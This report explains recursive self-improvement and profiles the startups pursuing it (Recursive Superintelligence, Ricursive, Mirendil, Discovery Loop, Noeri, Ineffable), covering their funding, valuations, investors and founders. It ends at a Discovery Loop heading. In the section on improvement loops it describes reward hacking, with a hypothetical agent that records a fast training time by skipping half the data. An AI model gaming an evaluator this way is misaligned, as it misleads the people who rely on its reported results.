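# Startups pursuing recursive self-improvement in 2025 and 2026: funding, founders and technical claims

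## What recursive self-improvement means and which startups claim it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system makes a better AI system, which is then better at making the next one. Researchers have discussed the idea since the 1960s, and large AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI are pursuing it alongside their main business. In 2025 and 2026, investors began funding startups focused on it. Four new companies, Recursive Superintelligence, Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop, had together announced about $3.4 billion in funding by early December 2026. All four promise AI that improves AI, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

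Discussions of recursive self-improvement usually start with an argument that the British mathematician I. J. Good made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design still better machines, and Good wrote that this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*).

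Good's argument assumes a machine that already outdoes every human engineer. The startups begin with systems that write code well but do many other things badly, so they need a separate reason to think self-improvement can get started. Richard Socher, who co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, argues that it can because AI is code and AI can now code, in The Star's *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI*, a reprint from the New York Times. Sceptics in the same article answer that the technology is a long way from doing without people, who still supply the new ideas.

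### Three uses of one phrase

Founders, investors and reporters use "recursive self-improvement", or the looser "self-improving AI", for three different things.

Startups sometimes use "recursive self-improvement" to mean a system that gets better at a task. Noeri, founded by two Stanford professors, sells businesses AI agents of this kind. An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. On its website, *The plural of intelligence*, Noeri promises that "every task, failure and correction becomes a lesson".

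Sometimes they mean a system that speeds up AI research while people direct it. This is one form of automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers with or without human direction. Mirendil (2026) reports that a single researcher, working with agents, pretrained a coding model from scratch in three and a half months on less than $10 million of computing. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a model, and uses general data. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026), the researcher chose which ideas to pursue and which results to trust, and the agents ran the experiments.

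In the strictest sense, recursive self-improvement is a closed loop in which each round of improvement produces the system that carries out the next. Only this sense matches the definition at the top, and three hypothetical cases show why.

Suppose a software firm has a model that drafts replies to customers. Staff correct the drafts, and every week the firm's engineers tune the model on the corrections. After a year the drafts are far better, but the engineers still use the tuning procedure they wrote in the first week, and the model has not become any better at tuning models.

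Suppose a laboratory asks an agent to speed up a training script, the program that runs a model's training, and the agent cuts a ten-hour run to eight. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, an article for the German magazine Der Spiegel, Schlak (2026) describes tests in which AI improved pieces of code that control how quickly a model trains. In these cases AI has improved the making of AI. But if the laboratory uses the faster script to train a speech recogniser, the agent's own abilities stay the same, so there is no reason to expect it to do better on the next script.

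The laboratory could instead use the faster script to train the agent's successor, spend the two saved hours on extra training, and then set the successor to work on the script. The process is recursive if the successor finds savings that its predecessor missed, because the first agent's improvement has then helped produce an agent that is better at making improvements.

If $R$ is whatever does the improving and $P$ is whatever it improves, ordinary improvement is $P_{n+1} = R(P_n)$, with the same $R$ in every pass. For the customer-service model, $R$ is the engineers and their tuning procedure, and for the speech recogniser, it is the agent. In recursive improvement, $R$ and $P$ are the same system, so $R_{n+1} = R_n(R_n)$, and each pass changes the system that runs the next one.

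The definition therefore has two conditions: the output has to become the system that runs the next pass, and that system has to be better at improving AI than the one before it. A laboratory could meet only the first condition if the successor wrote more pleasant prose but optimised scripts no better than the old agent did. The definition does not determine how large the gains are from pass to pass, or whether they grow or shrink.

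Neither condition depends on whether people are involved. A loop is still closed if a person approves each new agent before it starts work. An agent that works unsupervised for a month on someone else's models is autonomous but not recursive.

According to Schlak, Anthropic says that its developers use AI to write more than 80 percent of the code for its AI systems. Some of that code presumably helps produce the next model, which then writes code itself, so the AI's output does feed back into its improvement. But people are involved at every point. Developers check the code line by line because the model too often invents something that does not work, and they decide which part of the system needs improving. Zitong Yang, who wrote his Stanford doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, concludes that this is a real gain for the individual developer but not yet recursive self-improvement.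 His conclusion seems right for now, but the difference between such a laboratory and a closed loop is the share of the work that the machine does, which can gradually increase. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* makes a similar point, arguing that automated AI research is unlikely to arrive as one recognisable event.

### The parts of an improvement loop

An improvement loop is one pass of proposing a change, testing it, and keeping or rejecting it. Its four parts all appear in the training script example. The proposal is the agent's idea for a change, such as fetching the next batch of data while the processor is still busy with the last one. The experiment is a training run with that change, perhaps on a small model to save money. The evaluator is the test or program that scores the result, here a clock plus a check that the trained model is no worse than before.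 Selection is the decision about what to keep and what to try next.

In Schlak's article, Jeff Clune, a computer scientist and co-founder of Recursive Superintelligence, likens the procedure to ordinary science: researchers turn an idea into an experiment, see whether the data support it, and pick the next experiment. Jeff Dean, the former Google chief scientist who co-founded Discovery Loop, listed nearly the same steps when he announced the company. According to Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026), they were to propose a hypothesis, run the experiment, evaluate the result and learn from it.

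More than twenty years ago, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that would change its own code only after proving mathematically that the change would make it more intelligent. Such a proof would replace both the experiment and the evaluator and be far more reliable than a test score, but it is extremely hard to construct. Recursive and Discovery Loop both describe systems that run experiments instead, so they depend on how good their evaluators are.

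A loop most easily goes wrong at the evaluator. Without the check on quality, the agent in the example could record an excellent time by skipping half the training data. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Timing a run is at least simple, quick and hard to dispute, but nobody has a comparable way to judge whether a research idea is good. Yang calls verification "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems", because a system that cannot tell good work from bad may stall after its first pass. Anthropic's developers do the evaluator's job by hand when they read Claude's code line by line.

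The simplest selection rule keeps only the best version so far. Open-ended search, which several of Recursive's founders specialise in, keeps a growing archive of varied solutions and builds new ones from them, without one fixed goal. A change that looks useless today may turn out to be the right starting point later, but the system must also store and revisit many changes that never prove useful.

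Loops can also run in parallel, which allows more passes in the same amount of time but is easy to mistake for recursion. In *Discovery Loop*, Radical Ventures, one of the lead investors in the company of that name, contrasts people, who run experiments in series, with AI systems that run thousands in parallel. CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion* reports that the company says it has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, in which agents work on its models and infrastructure. If one unchanging agent ran them all, that would be a lot of automated AI research but not recursive self-improvement. Showing recursion would require counting how many of the accepted changes went into the agents that ran later passes and measuring whether those agents then did better.

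### Which companies count

This comparison includes startups that name the improvement of AI by AI as their central product or method. It selects them by what they claim because none would qualify by what they have achieved. Schlak reports that no AI can yet create a complete, improved copy of itself. Clune puts the probability of a self-improving AI at around 10 percent within two years and 50 percent within five.

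This list covers new firms founded around recursive self-improvement. It leaves out Anthropic and OpenAI, which also pursue it but sell general-purpose models and would be large companies without it. *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Japanese AI company Sakana AI, announced a laboratory dedicated to recursive self-improvement. Sakana falls just outside the list because the laboratory is a research group inside an existing company.

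Four companies pass clearly enough to form the core.

**Recursive Superintelligence** makes the most literal claim. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* quotes the company's launch statement, which calls AI that "recursively improves itself" the fastest path to superintelligence, meaning a machine that solves virtually any kind of problem better than people do. The company plans to automate AI research first and other sciences afterwards. In Amazon's *Recursive signs 410 million multi year collaboration with AWS*, Socher talks about closing the loop "properly", which implies that the company has not yet done so.

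**Ricursive Intelligence**, spelled with an i, is a different company with different founders. Ricursive Intelligence (2025) describes AI models that design the next generation of chips, which are then used to train more advanced AI models. The process is recursive only if those more advanced models then design the chips after that.

**Mirendil** builds agents that do AI research. It is the hardest of the four to classify because its description of its goal has changed. When it announced its first funding in June 2026, SiliconANGLE reported that the goal was a system that can autonomously upgrade itself. By November, Mirendil was writing about "democratizing" AI research and about one person doing work that used to need a team, which is automated AI research under human direction. This report includes the company because its product in both versions is AI that develops AI. Mirendil also says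 it runs every day on Lor, its own system of agents, so it has at least the beginnings of a closed loop in which its agents help improve its agents.

**Discovery Loop** aims to automate "machine learning, science, and engineering", according to Jeff Dean's launch thread, which an investor reprinted in *Jeff Dean on launching Discovery Loop* (Jacobs). It is starting with machine learning research and will be its own first customer. Being its own customer matters more to the definition of recursive self-improvement than the breadth of its mission, because only work on its own systems can feed back into them.

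Two more companies are borderline. **Noeri** calls itself a lab building self-improving AI, but most of what it sells resembles the customer-service model above, in which a client's agents get better at the client's work. According to its press release, Noeri's AI also revises the tools, instructions and sometimes the underlying models around a task, and sends each change to a person for approval. Noeri's research programme also includes automating AI development. If this process also improved the part of the product that proposes changes, Noeri would move into the core group.

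**Ineffable Intelligence**, the London company of former Google DeepMind researcher David Silver, plans to build "superlearners", agents that learn new abilities by trial and error in simulated environments, without human data, according to City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*. Such an agent influences what it learns next, because its current abilities determine what it experiences. But it could keep learning indefinitely with a learning method that people wrote and only people revise. Under the definition used here, that is getting better at tasks, not recursive self-improvement. The company is still relevant because Silver says he aims to build a superintelligence that discovers new science for itself, which would presumably include advances in AI research.

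Other well-funded laboratories do not count as recursive self-improvement startups, although the press often groups them with these companies as "neolabs", startups that do research before they build products. Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco company, wants to train AI with less data and computing power, and its staff have been writing their own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). At its seed round, the company talked of possibly replacing gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model during training, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. This work could yield much better AI, but people are doing it, and the company does not present AI as the improver. AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's company, is excluded for a similar reason. It works on world models, internal simulations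 with which an AI system predicts the consequences of its actions, and that choice of what to build leaves open whether people or AI should build it.

### Venture terms and a timeline

These companies' funding announcements use a few venture capital terms. A seed round is usually a startup's first large sale of shares to investors, and a Series A is the second. The names indicate order but are a poor guide to size. For example, Discovery Loop's seed round was larger than Mirendil's Series A. The lead investor negotiates the terms of a round, and other investors join on those terms. A company in stealth operates without public announcements.

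A startup's pre-money valuation is the price investors put on the whole company before their money goes in, and its post-money valuation is that price plus the new money. While Ineffable Intelligence's deal was still under negotiation, The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* gave a pre-money valuation of roughly $4 billion. City AM later reported that the company had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion. The two valuations agree, because they differ by the $1.1 billion raised, and the new shareholders would hold about 22 percent of the company (1.1 divided by 5.1). Comparing the $4 billion figure with another startup's post-money valuation would understate Ineffable's relative value by about a fifth.

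Exactly one year separates Ricursive's launch from the close of Discovery Loop's seed round.

- **December 2, 2025:** Ricursive Intelligence launches with a $35 million seed round.
- **December 2025:** Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta leave Anthropic, as The Next Web (2026) reports; they go on to found Mirendil.
- **January 2026:** Ricursive has raised $335 million in total and reached a valuation of $4 billion with fewer than ten employees, according to Peddie, in *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*.
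- **May 13, 2026:** Recursive Superintelligence comes out of stealth with $650 million, a date that The Next Web (2026) gives in its report of the following day.
- **June 24, 2026:** Mirendil announces a $200 million seed round.
- **August 5, 2026:** Dean and three colleagues from Google announce Discovery Loop, whose launch the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) records.
- **September 7, 2026:** Ineffable Intelligence, by now a $5 billion company, adds six people with the title of co-founder, as reported by Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*.
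- **November 12, 2026:** Mirendil announces a $1 billion Series A, less than five months after its seed round.
- **November 16, 2026:** Noeri launches with $110 million, the subject of Dina (2026), in *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*.
- **December 2, 2026:** Discovery Loop announces the close of its $1.2 billion seed round, with a team of 43.

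## How much was raised, from whom and at what price

All six companies in this comparison have announced how much they raised but have published less about their valuations. For the two largest rounds among the four core companies, Mirendil's Series A and Discovery Loop's seed, the only valuations come from press reports citing unnamed sources.

The most reliable valuations come from the companies and their deal lawyers. Ricursive, the chip design company, gave a "final valuation" of $750 million when it announced its seed round. Latham & Watkins (2026), which advised Ricursive on its Series A, describes that round's $4 billion valuation as post-money, meaning it includes the $300 million raised. Cooley, Ineffable's law firm, also gives a post-money valuation, of $5.1 billion, in *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026). Recursive Superintelligence put its value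 at $4.65 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026).

The evidence for Mirendil's valuations is weaker. Dina (2026), in *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*, reports a seed valuation of $1 billion, and Rojas (2026), in *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*, reports "around $1 billion". Neither says whether the figure includes the new money. Mirendil did not give a valuation when it announced its Series A. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, the Wall Street Journal reported a $5 billion valuation for that round, citing people familiar with the deal.

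Discovery Loop did not publish a valuation either, though *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) names the investors and gives the size of the team. Inc. Russia notes that Noeri has not disclosed its valuation.

The table lists the rounds in the order in which the companies announced them. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Round | Announced | Raised | Valuation | Lead investors | Staff | Who states the figures |
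|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ricursive, seed | Dec 2, 2025 | $35M | $750M | Sequoia Capital | – | The company (Ricursive Intelligence) |
| Ricursive, Series A | Jan 26, 2026 | $300M | $4B post-money | Lightspeed | Fewer than 10 | The company and its lawyers (Latham & Watkins); staff from Peddie |
| Ineffable, seed | Apr 27, 2026 | $1.1B | $5.1B post-money | Sequoia Capital, Lightspeed | – | The company and its lawyers (Cooley) |
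| Recursive | May 13, 2026 | $650M | $4.65B | GV, Greycroft | More than 25 | The company; staff from SiliconANGLE |
| Mirendil, seed | June 24, 2026 | $200M | About $1B | Andreessen Horowitz, Kleiner Perkins | – | Press reports (Dina; Rojas) |
| Mirendil, Series A | Nov 12, 2026 | $1B | $5B, unconfirmed | Kleiner Perkins, Clearlake Capital | – | Amount from the company (Mirendil); valuation from unnamed sources |
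| Noeri | Nov 16, 2026 | $110M | – | Menlo Ventures | – | The company (Noeri) |
| Discovery Loop, seed | Dec 2, 2026 | $1.2B | – | Radical Ventures, Khosla Ventures | 43 | The company (Dean) |

Each valuation is extrapolated from the sale of a small part of the company. Ricursive's Series A investors paid $300 million for 7.5 percent, which values the whole company at $4 billion, though nobody has offered that much for all of it. Venture investors also usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before founders and staff receive anything if the company sells for a low price. An ordinary share is therefore worth somewhat less than the headline valuation implies.

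Three of the companies had announced no newer valuation as of their latest press coverage or statements. Ricursive still had the same two rounds and the same $4 billion valuation in October 2026, according to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026). Recursive repeated its $4.65 billion valuation in July, and Kahn still gave Ineffable's as $5 billion in September. Discovery Loop may be raising more, since it was reportedly seeking money at a far higher valuation in September.

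### Reported terms and final terms

The press reported several of these rounds before the companies announced them, and the early figures are not always comparable with the later ones. In April 2026, for example, the Financial Times reported that Recursive had raised at least $500 million at a pre-money valuation of $4 billion, as summarised in The Decoder's *Self-improving AI startup Recursive Superintelligence pulls in $500 million*. So many investors wanted to join that the round might have grown to $1 billion. In May the company announced $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion.

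The 16 percent difference between the two valuations, a month apart, comes from the new investment rather than a higher price. Investors valued the existing company at $4.0 billion and paid in $0.65 billion, which makes $4.65 billion. The May figure must therefore be a post-money valuation, although Recursive did not label it as one. The new investors would hold about 14 percent of the company (0.65 divided by 4.65), leaving about 86 percent with the founders, the staff and any earlier shareholders. This assumes that the whole $650 million bought newly issued shares and that the reported $4 billion was exact.

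The amount raised did change, which affected how much of the company the existing owners gave up. At the fixed pre-money valuation of $4 billion, new investors would have received 11 percent for $500 million or 20 percent for $1 billion. Recursive stopped much nearer the lower amount, despite the demand. Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026) puts the total at "over $650m", so the new investors' share may be slightly above 14 percent.

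Press reports during the other negotiations have also held up where a later announcement allows a check. The early figures for Ineffable were close to its final terms. In September 2026, according to Rojas, reports said that Mirendil was negotiating a round of up to $1 billion, led by Kleiner Perkins, at a $5 billion valuation. Two months later the company announced a $1 billion round with Kleiner Perkins as one of two lead investors. This match makes the reported valuation credible, but no named source has confirmed it. It is also unclear whether the valuation is pre-money or post-money. The Series A investors would hold 20 percent of the company if it is post-money and about 17 percent if it is pre-money.

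If both of Mirendil's valuations are post-money, its seed investors' stake quadrupled in value on paper in less than five months. They paid $200 million for 20 percent of the company. The Series A diluted them to 16 percent, which is worth $800 million at a $5 billion valuation. Kleiner Perkins led both rounds, so it helped set the price that raised the value of its own earlier shares. Clearlake Capital, which led the Series A with it, was not among the named seed investors and presumably had no earlier stake to protect, so there is less reason to distrust the price than if Kleiner Perkins had set it alone.

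Ricursive's valuation rose even faster. Its seed investors paid $35 million for just under 5 percent of the company in December 2025, if the seed round's "final valuation" was post-money. Eight weeks later, the Series A valued the company at $3.7 billion pre-money, nearly five times the seed valuation. Lightspeed led the Series A, and Sequoia, which had led the seed round, also invested.

Discovery Loop's price is the least certain. In August 2026 Business Insider reported that the company was discussing raising $1 billion at a valuation of around $10 billion. On September 11 it reported that the company was seeking to raise funds again, this time at a valuation of around $50 billion. Reuters, in a story carried by CNA (*AI startup Discovery Loop seeks around $50 billion valuation, Business Insider reports*), wrote that the second report came from people familiar with the matter, that the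 terms could change and that the company might not find investors at that price. The company did not immediately respond to Reuters.

The $1.2 billion round that closed in December could have been priced at $10 billion or $50 billion post-money, which would give the investors 12 percent or 2.4 percent of the company. The lower price looks more likely. Mint's *AI Startup Discovery Loop, founded by former Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean* notes that Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the first round, which the company announced in August, and Dean names the same two firms as leads of the seed round that closed in December. The December round therefore seems to be the August round under its final terms, and the $50 billion would belong to a separate round that the company has not announced. The $50 billion is also only a price the company is seeking, which is much weaker evidence than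 a price investors have paid.

### What the rounds add up to

Ricursive has raised $335 million, Recursive $650 million, and Mirendil and Discovery Loop $1.2 billion each, for a total of about $3.4 billion. Mirendil and Discovery Loop account for 71 percent of it. The companies announced $2.2 billion of the total between November 12 and December 2, 2026. Adding Noeri and Ineffable brings the total to about $4.6 billion.

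The $1.2 billion total is probably a little too low because it covers only the two announced rounds. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that Nvidia made a further investment in Mirendil after the seed round and that Mirendil disclosed it without giving the amount.

Other counts give different totals because they include different companies. Huxiu's *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026), republished from the Chinese startup outlet Xiaofanzhuo, puts investment in recursive self-improvement at more than $3 billion in the half-year to mid-October and more than $5 billion since January. Xiaofanzhuo calls its count incomplete. The half-year figure is easy to reproduce: Ineffable's $1.1 billion, Recursive's $650 million, Mirendil's seed round and the article's figure of $1 billion for Discovery Loop add up to $2.95 billion, and some Chinese startups make up the rest. The figure since January is harder to match. Adding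 Ricursive's Series A brings the sum to only $3.25 billion, so the count must include substantial funding for companies outside this comparison.

The Chinese rounds in that count are much smaller. 超衍智能 (Chaoyan Zhineng) raised nearly 400 million yuan (tens of millions of dollars) in two rounds within three months of its founding. 元环智能 (Yuanhuan Zhineng) raised early funding from Shunwei Capital and a Shanghai government fund for future industries. Baidu, the search company, bought a stake in a third company for one billion yuan.

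The four startups' combined funding of $3.4 billion is less than half a percent of the capital expenditure that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026. Those plans totalled about $725 billion, according to a count made after the companies' first-quarter results and reported by Tom's Hardware (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Most of that goes into data centres and the equipment in them.

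Only part of the large companies' $725 billion supports AI research, because their data centres also run search engines, advertising and the software of millions of cloud customers. The startups have to pay salaries out of their $3.4 billion and will presumably make it last for more than a year. The first difference narrows the gap and the second widens it, but the first is far too small to close a gap of more than two hundredfold, so the startups cannot hope to win by owning more hardware.

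These startups have, however, raised a lot of money per person. Discovery Loop has raised about $28 million for each of its 43 team members. Recursive had more than 25 employees at launch according to SiliconANGLE and fewer than 30 according to Tech.eu, so it had raised between $22 million and $25 million per employee. Ricursive had raised more than $33 million per employee by January.

Salaries alone cannot explain sums this large. If each person at Discovery Loop cost $2 million a year, the whole team would use about 7 percent of the seed round annually. Some AI researchers earn far more than that, but the other obvious use for the money is computing power. Ricursive planned to spend its Series A on hiring and on the infrastructure that trains its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ricursive Intelligence nabs $300M to speed up chip design with AI* (2026). Much of the money invested in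 these companies will therefore go to firms that make chips and run data centres, several of which are also investors.

### The investors that appear again and again

Seven investors have put money into at least two of the six companies. A dash means that neither the company nor its advisers have named that investor.

| Investor | Ricursive | Recursive | Mirendil | Discovery Loop | Noeri | Ineffable |
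|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Series A | Yes | After seed | – | Yes | Yes |
| Alphabet, with Google and GV | – | Co-lead | Series A | Yes | – | Yes |
| Lightspeed | Lead, Series A | – | – | Yes | – | Co-lead |
| Sequoia Capital | Lead, seed; also Series A | – | – | – | – | Co-lead |
| Kleiner Perkins | – | – | Co-lead, both rounds | Yes | – | – |
| Doerr Capital | – | – | Series A | Yes | – | – |
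| DST Global | Series A | – | – | – | – | Yes |

Alphabet and its subsidiaries have backed four of the six companies, all of which have founders who used to work for the group. These investments are easy to undercount because they were made under three names: Alphabet, the parent company; Google, its main business; and GV, formerly Google Ventures, its venture capital fund. GV co-led Recursive's round, Google invested in Mirendil and Ineffable, and Alphabet itself invested in Discovery Loop. Ashurst, the law firm that advised Google on the Ineffable deal, confirms that Google invested directly. The group is not among the named investors in Ricursive, whose founders also came from Google.

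Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has invested in every company here except Discovery Loop. AMD, its main rival in those chips, has invested in only one of the companies, Recursive, through its venture arm. Nvidia took part in the same round.

Venture capital firms have also invested in more than one of these companies. Kleiner Perkins has backed Mirendil and Discovery Loop, which are both building agents to do AI research. Lightspeed has backed Ricursive, Ineffable and Discovery Loop, which have quite different technical plans. Because of this overlap, the six investor lists represent fewer independent judgements than their combined length suggests, so the number of prominent backers is weaker evidence that the idea is sound. A firm that backs several competitors may also think that each of them will probably fail. The later section on funding a lab with no product covers why investors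 accept such odds.

Discovery Loop has by far the longest list of individual investors, with more than 200 in its seed round. Dean names several famous scientists among them, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI; Jennifer Doudna, who co-developed the gene-editing method CRISPR; and Yann LeCun, whose own company, AMI Labs, is pursuing a different route to better AI. Dean does not say how much any of them invested, but some of the cheques may have been small, since so many people shared the round with six institutional investors. Some individuals may also have invested as much out of regard for the founders as from a belief in recursive self-improvement.

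Ineffable is the only one of the six with a government among its named backers. UKTN (2026) lists the British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank, and Sovereign AI, the government's fund for AI companies. George Mills, an investment director at the bank, said it was pleased to back strategically important businesses "to scale and stay in the UK", so the British state is investing partly to keep the company in the country. One of the co-founders Ineffable added in September joined from another of its backers, the venture firm Flying Fish.

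### When a supplier funds its own customer

A chip maker or cloud provider that invests in an AI startup can get some of its money back as sales. Suppose a chip maker pays $100 million for 10 percent of a new laboratory, and the laboratory spends $60 million of that on the chip maker's processors. If the processors cost $20 million to make, the chip maker earns a $40 million profit on the sale, which reduces the net cost of its stake to $60 million. It breaks even if the laboratory turns out to be worth $600 million, while an investor that paid the same price but sold the laboratory nothing needs it to be worth $1 billion.

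The discount exists only if the investment caused the sale. The chip maker would have earned the $40 million anyway if the laboratory would have bought the same processors with another investor's money, or if processors were scarce and another customer was waiting to buy them. Because demand for AI chips has been so strong, the true discount for a company like Nvidia may be small, and its reasons for investing may have more to do with keeping promising customers on its hardware.

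A supplier that does get a discount can afford to pay more for shares than they are worth to anyone else, which would make valuations less informative. This is a limited concern for most of these rounds, because the lead investor negotiates the price, and venture capital and private investment firms led seven of the eight rounds in the table without a supplier as co-lead. In the eighth, Recursive's, Greycroft shared the lead with GV, whose parent company rents out computing power.

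If a startup fails, a supplier that owns part of it loses a customer as well as its investment, a risk that other investors do not have. The startup may get scarce processors more easily, but it could find it awkward to switch to a competitor of its shareholder.

Three of the companies get computing from a shareholder. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Ineffable has chosen Google Cloud as its infrastructure partner and will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors there. Google and Nvidia both invested in Ineffable's seed round. Nvidia put in at least $250 million, according to a report in The Next Web cited by Quartz (2026), which would be about 23 percent of the money raised and nearly 5 percent of the company. Mirendil has a multi-year agreement with Google Cloud to use both Google's own AI processors and Nvidia's, and both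 firms are also shareholders in Mirendil. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described Alphabet as a founding investor in Discovery Loop and its cloud partner, according to Mint.

Recursive and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, announced a $410 million agreement on July 28, 2026, eleven weeks after Recursive came out of stealth. Recursive is buying computing from AWS to run its automated AI research system, and the two companies plan to develop infrastructure for such research together. Amazon describes the agreement as "multi-year" but does not give the number of years or say whether the $410 million is a guaranteed minimum or an expected total.

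If Recursive spends the full amount, it will pay AWS the equivalent of 63 percent of the $650 million it raised. That would leave $240 million for salaries and everything else, unless it earns revenue or raises more. The agreement would cost about $137 million a year if spread evenly over three years, or $82 million a year over five. The same amount would pay for more than 40 pretraining projects like Mirendil's, at less than $10 million each, although a system that constantly runs experiments on itself may use computing much faster than a single training run. Jason Bennett, who heads AWS's business with startups, said in the announcement that self-improving AI "creates a compounding demand for compute". AWS sells computing and would benefit from that demand.

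Recursive is paying Amazon for cloud computing with money raised from Alphabet, Greycroft, Nvidia and AMD. Amazon is not among its named investors. Some of the money could still return to Nvidia and AMD, because AWS rents out their processors alongside chips that Amazon designs itself. The announcement does not specify which chips Recursive will use. Alphabet helped lead the round, but its investment did not stop Recursive from signing with Amazon, one of Alphabet's main competitors in cloud computing.

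Some of Noeri's investors may also be its customers. The networking company Cisco, the data storage and analysis company Snowflake, and Nvidia joined its round as strategic investors, meaning investors with a business interest in what the startup makes. Noeri says it is already working with partners in several industries, including some of its investors. Because shareholders have extra reasons to try a company's product, partnerships with investors are weaker evidence of demand than sales to outsiders would be. Noeri has not disclosed its revenue or number of paying customers, according to Inc. Russia.

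## Who the founders are and what they left

Most of these companies had no product when they raised their money, so investors were mainly investing in the founders. In its note on Recursive, GV describes the companies it looks for as "human capital companies at their core". Much of the public detail about the founders' careers comes from investors like GV, who are probably reliable on job titles but have a reason to give the founders too much credit for results.

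### Recursive Superintelligence

Of Recursive's eight founders, Jeff Clune has done the work closest to its central claim. His group at the University of British Columbia helped create the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and tests each new version. The paper describing it has five authors, and at least four of them, including Clune, now work at Recursive. Amplify Partners' *Announcing our investment in Recursive Super Intelligence* names the other three as Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and Cong Lu. GV says that four employees wrote the paper "alongside" Clune, so it must be counting either Clune himself or the fifth author, Robert Lange, whom Amplify does not mention.

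Tim Rocktäschel, a professor at University College London and former principal scientist at Google DeepMind, worked on training methods that keep generating tasks at the edge of what an agent can do. Recursive needs similar methods because it wants its AI to find its own weaknesses and write its own tests.

Josh Tobin, the chief technology officer, was one of OpenAI's first 25 employees. He left to run Gantry, which helped engineers monitor and improve their deployed models, and then returned to OpenAI to lead Deep Research, an agent that researches a question online and writes a report. Tim Shi also joined OpenAI early and worked on AI that operates a computer. He then co-founded Cresta, which automates customer service, and became its chief technology officer.

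Yuandong Tian spent more than a decade at Meta, where part of his research was on making training more efficient. He co-developed GaLore, a method that reduces the memory needed to train a language model. This experience is useful at a company with far less computing power than Meta.

The other two researchers have less direct links to self-improvement. Alexey Dosovitskiy is the first author of the Vision Transformer paper, which applied the design behind modern language models to images. Caiming Xiong worked with Richard Socher at the AI startup MetaMind, then spent a decade at Salesforce turning research into products.

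Socher, Recursive's chief executive, founded MetaMind and became Salesforce's chief scientist after it bought the startup in 2016. He later co-founded You.com, which supplies web search to AI systems, and he still runs it. The Star called him You.com's chief executive in May 2026, and the World Economic Forum's profile, *Richard Socher*, lists him as chief executive of both You.com and Recursive and as a managing director of AIX Ventures, an investment firm.

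Reports differ on the role of Peter Norvig, the former Google research director who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. The Star says that Recursive hired him, while The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026) calls him an adviser. Both may be right, since companies do hire advisers. He is not one of the eight co-founders that GV and Amplify both list.

### Ricursive Intelligence and Mirendil

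Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who founded the chip design company Ricursive, created AlphaChip, an AI system that arranges components on a chip, while at Google. They started it in 2018 knowing little about chip design. In *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, an interview with their investor Sequoia Capital, Goldie recalls that Google's chip engineers were almost angry at the first results because the system had optimised a measure that academics use but the engineers did not care about. The founders then worked with the engineers on better measures and showed them new data every week for about two years.

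That experience is relevant to any improvement loop, because they had to fix a bad evaluator before their system became useful. They have also worked on training data for Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, so they know both the chips and the models that run on them.

Mirendil's founders have the careers that best match their company's claim. Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta met at Google in 2019, after one sent the other a cold email. Neyshabur co-led the Google group that built Minerva, an early model that could reason through hard mathematics, and both men later worked on Gemini. They moved to Anthropic in late 2024. Hamid (2026), a partner at Kleiner Perkins, writes in *Mirendil* that Neyshabur co-led a team at Anthropic that aimed to build an AI scientist, while Mehta started and led the effort to automate AI research.

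They left Anthropic in December 2025, so they had about a year to do this work there. They know how a leading laboratory approaches the problem, but a year is too short to assume they had solved it. Two others joined them at Mirendil: Shayan Salehian, an early engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, and Tara Rezaei, a recent MIT graduate who had been a student researcher at OpenAI. Hamid introduces Salehian and Rezaei as builders the founders brought along, and Dina names only Neyshabur and Mehta as founders.

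### Discovery Loop

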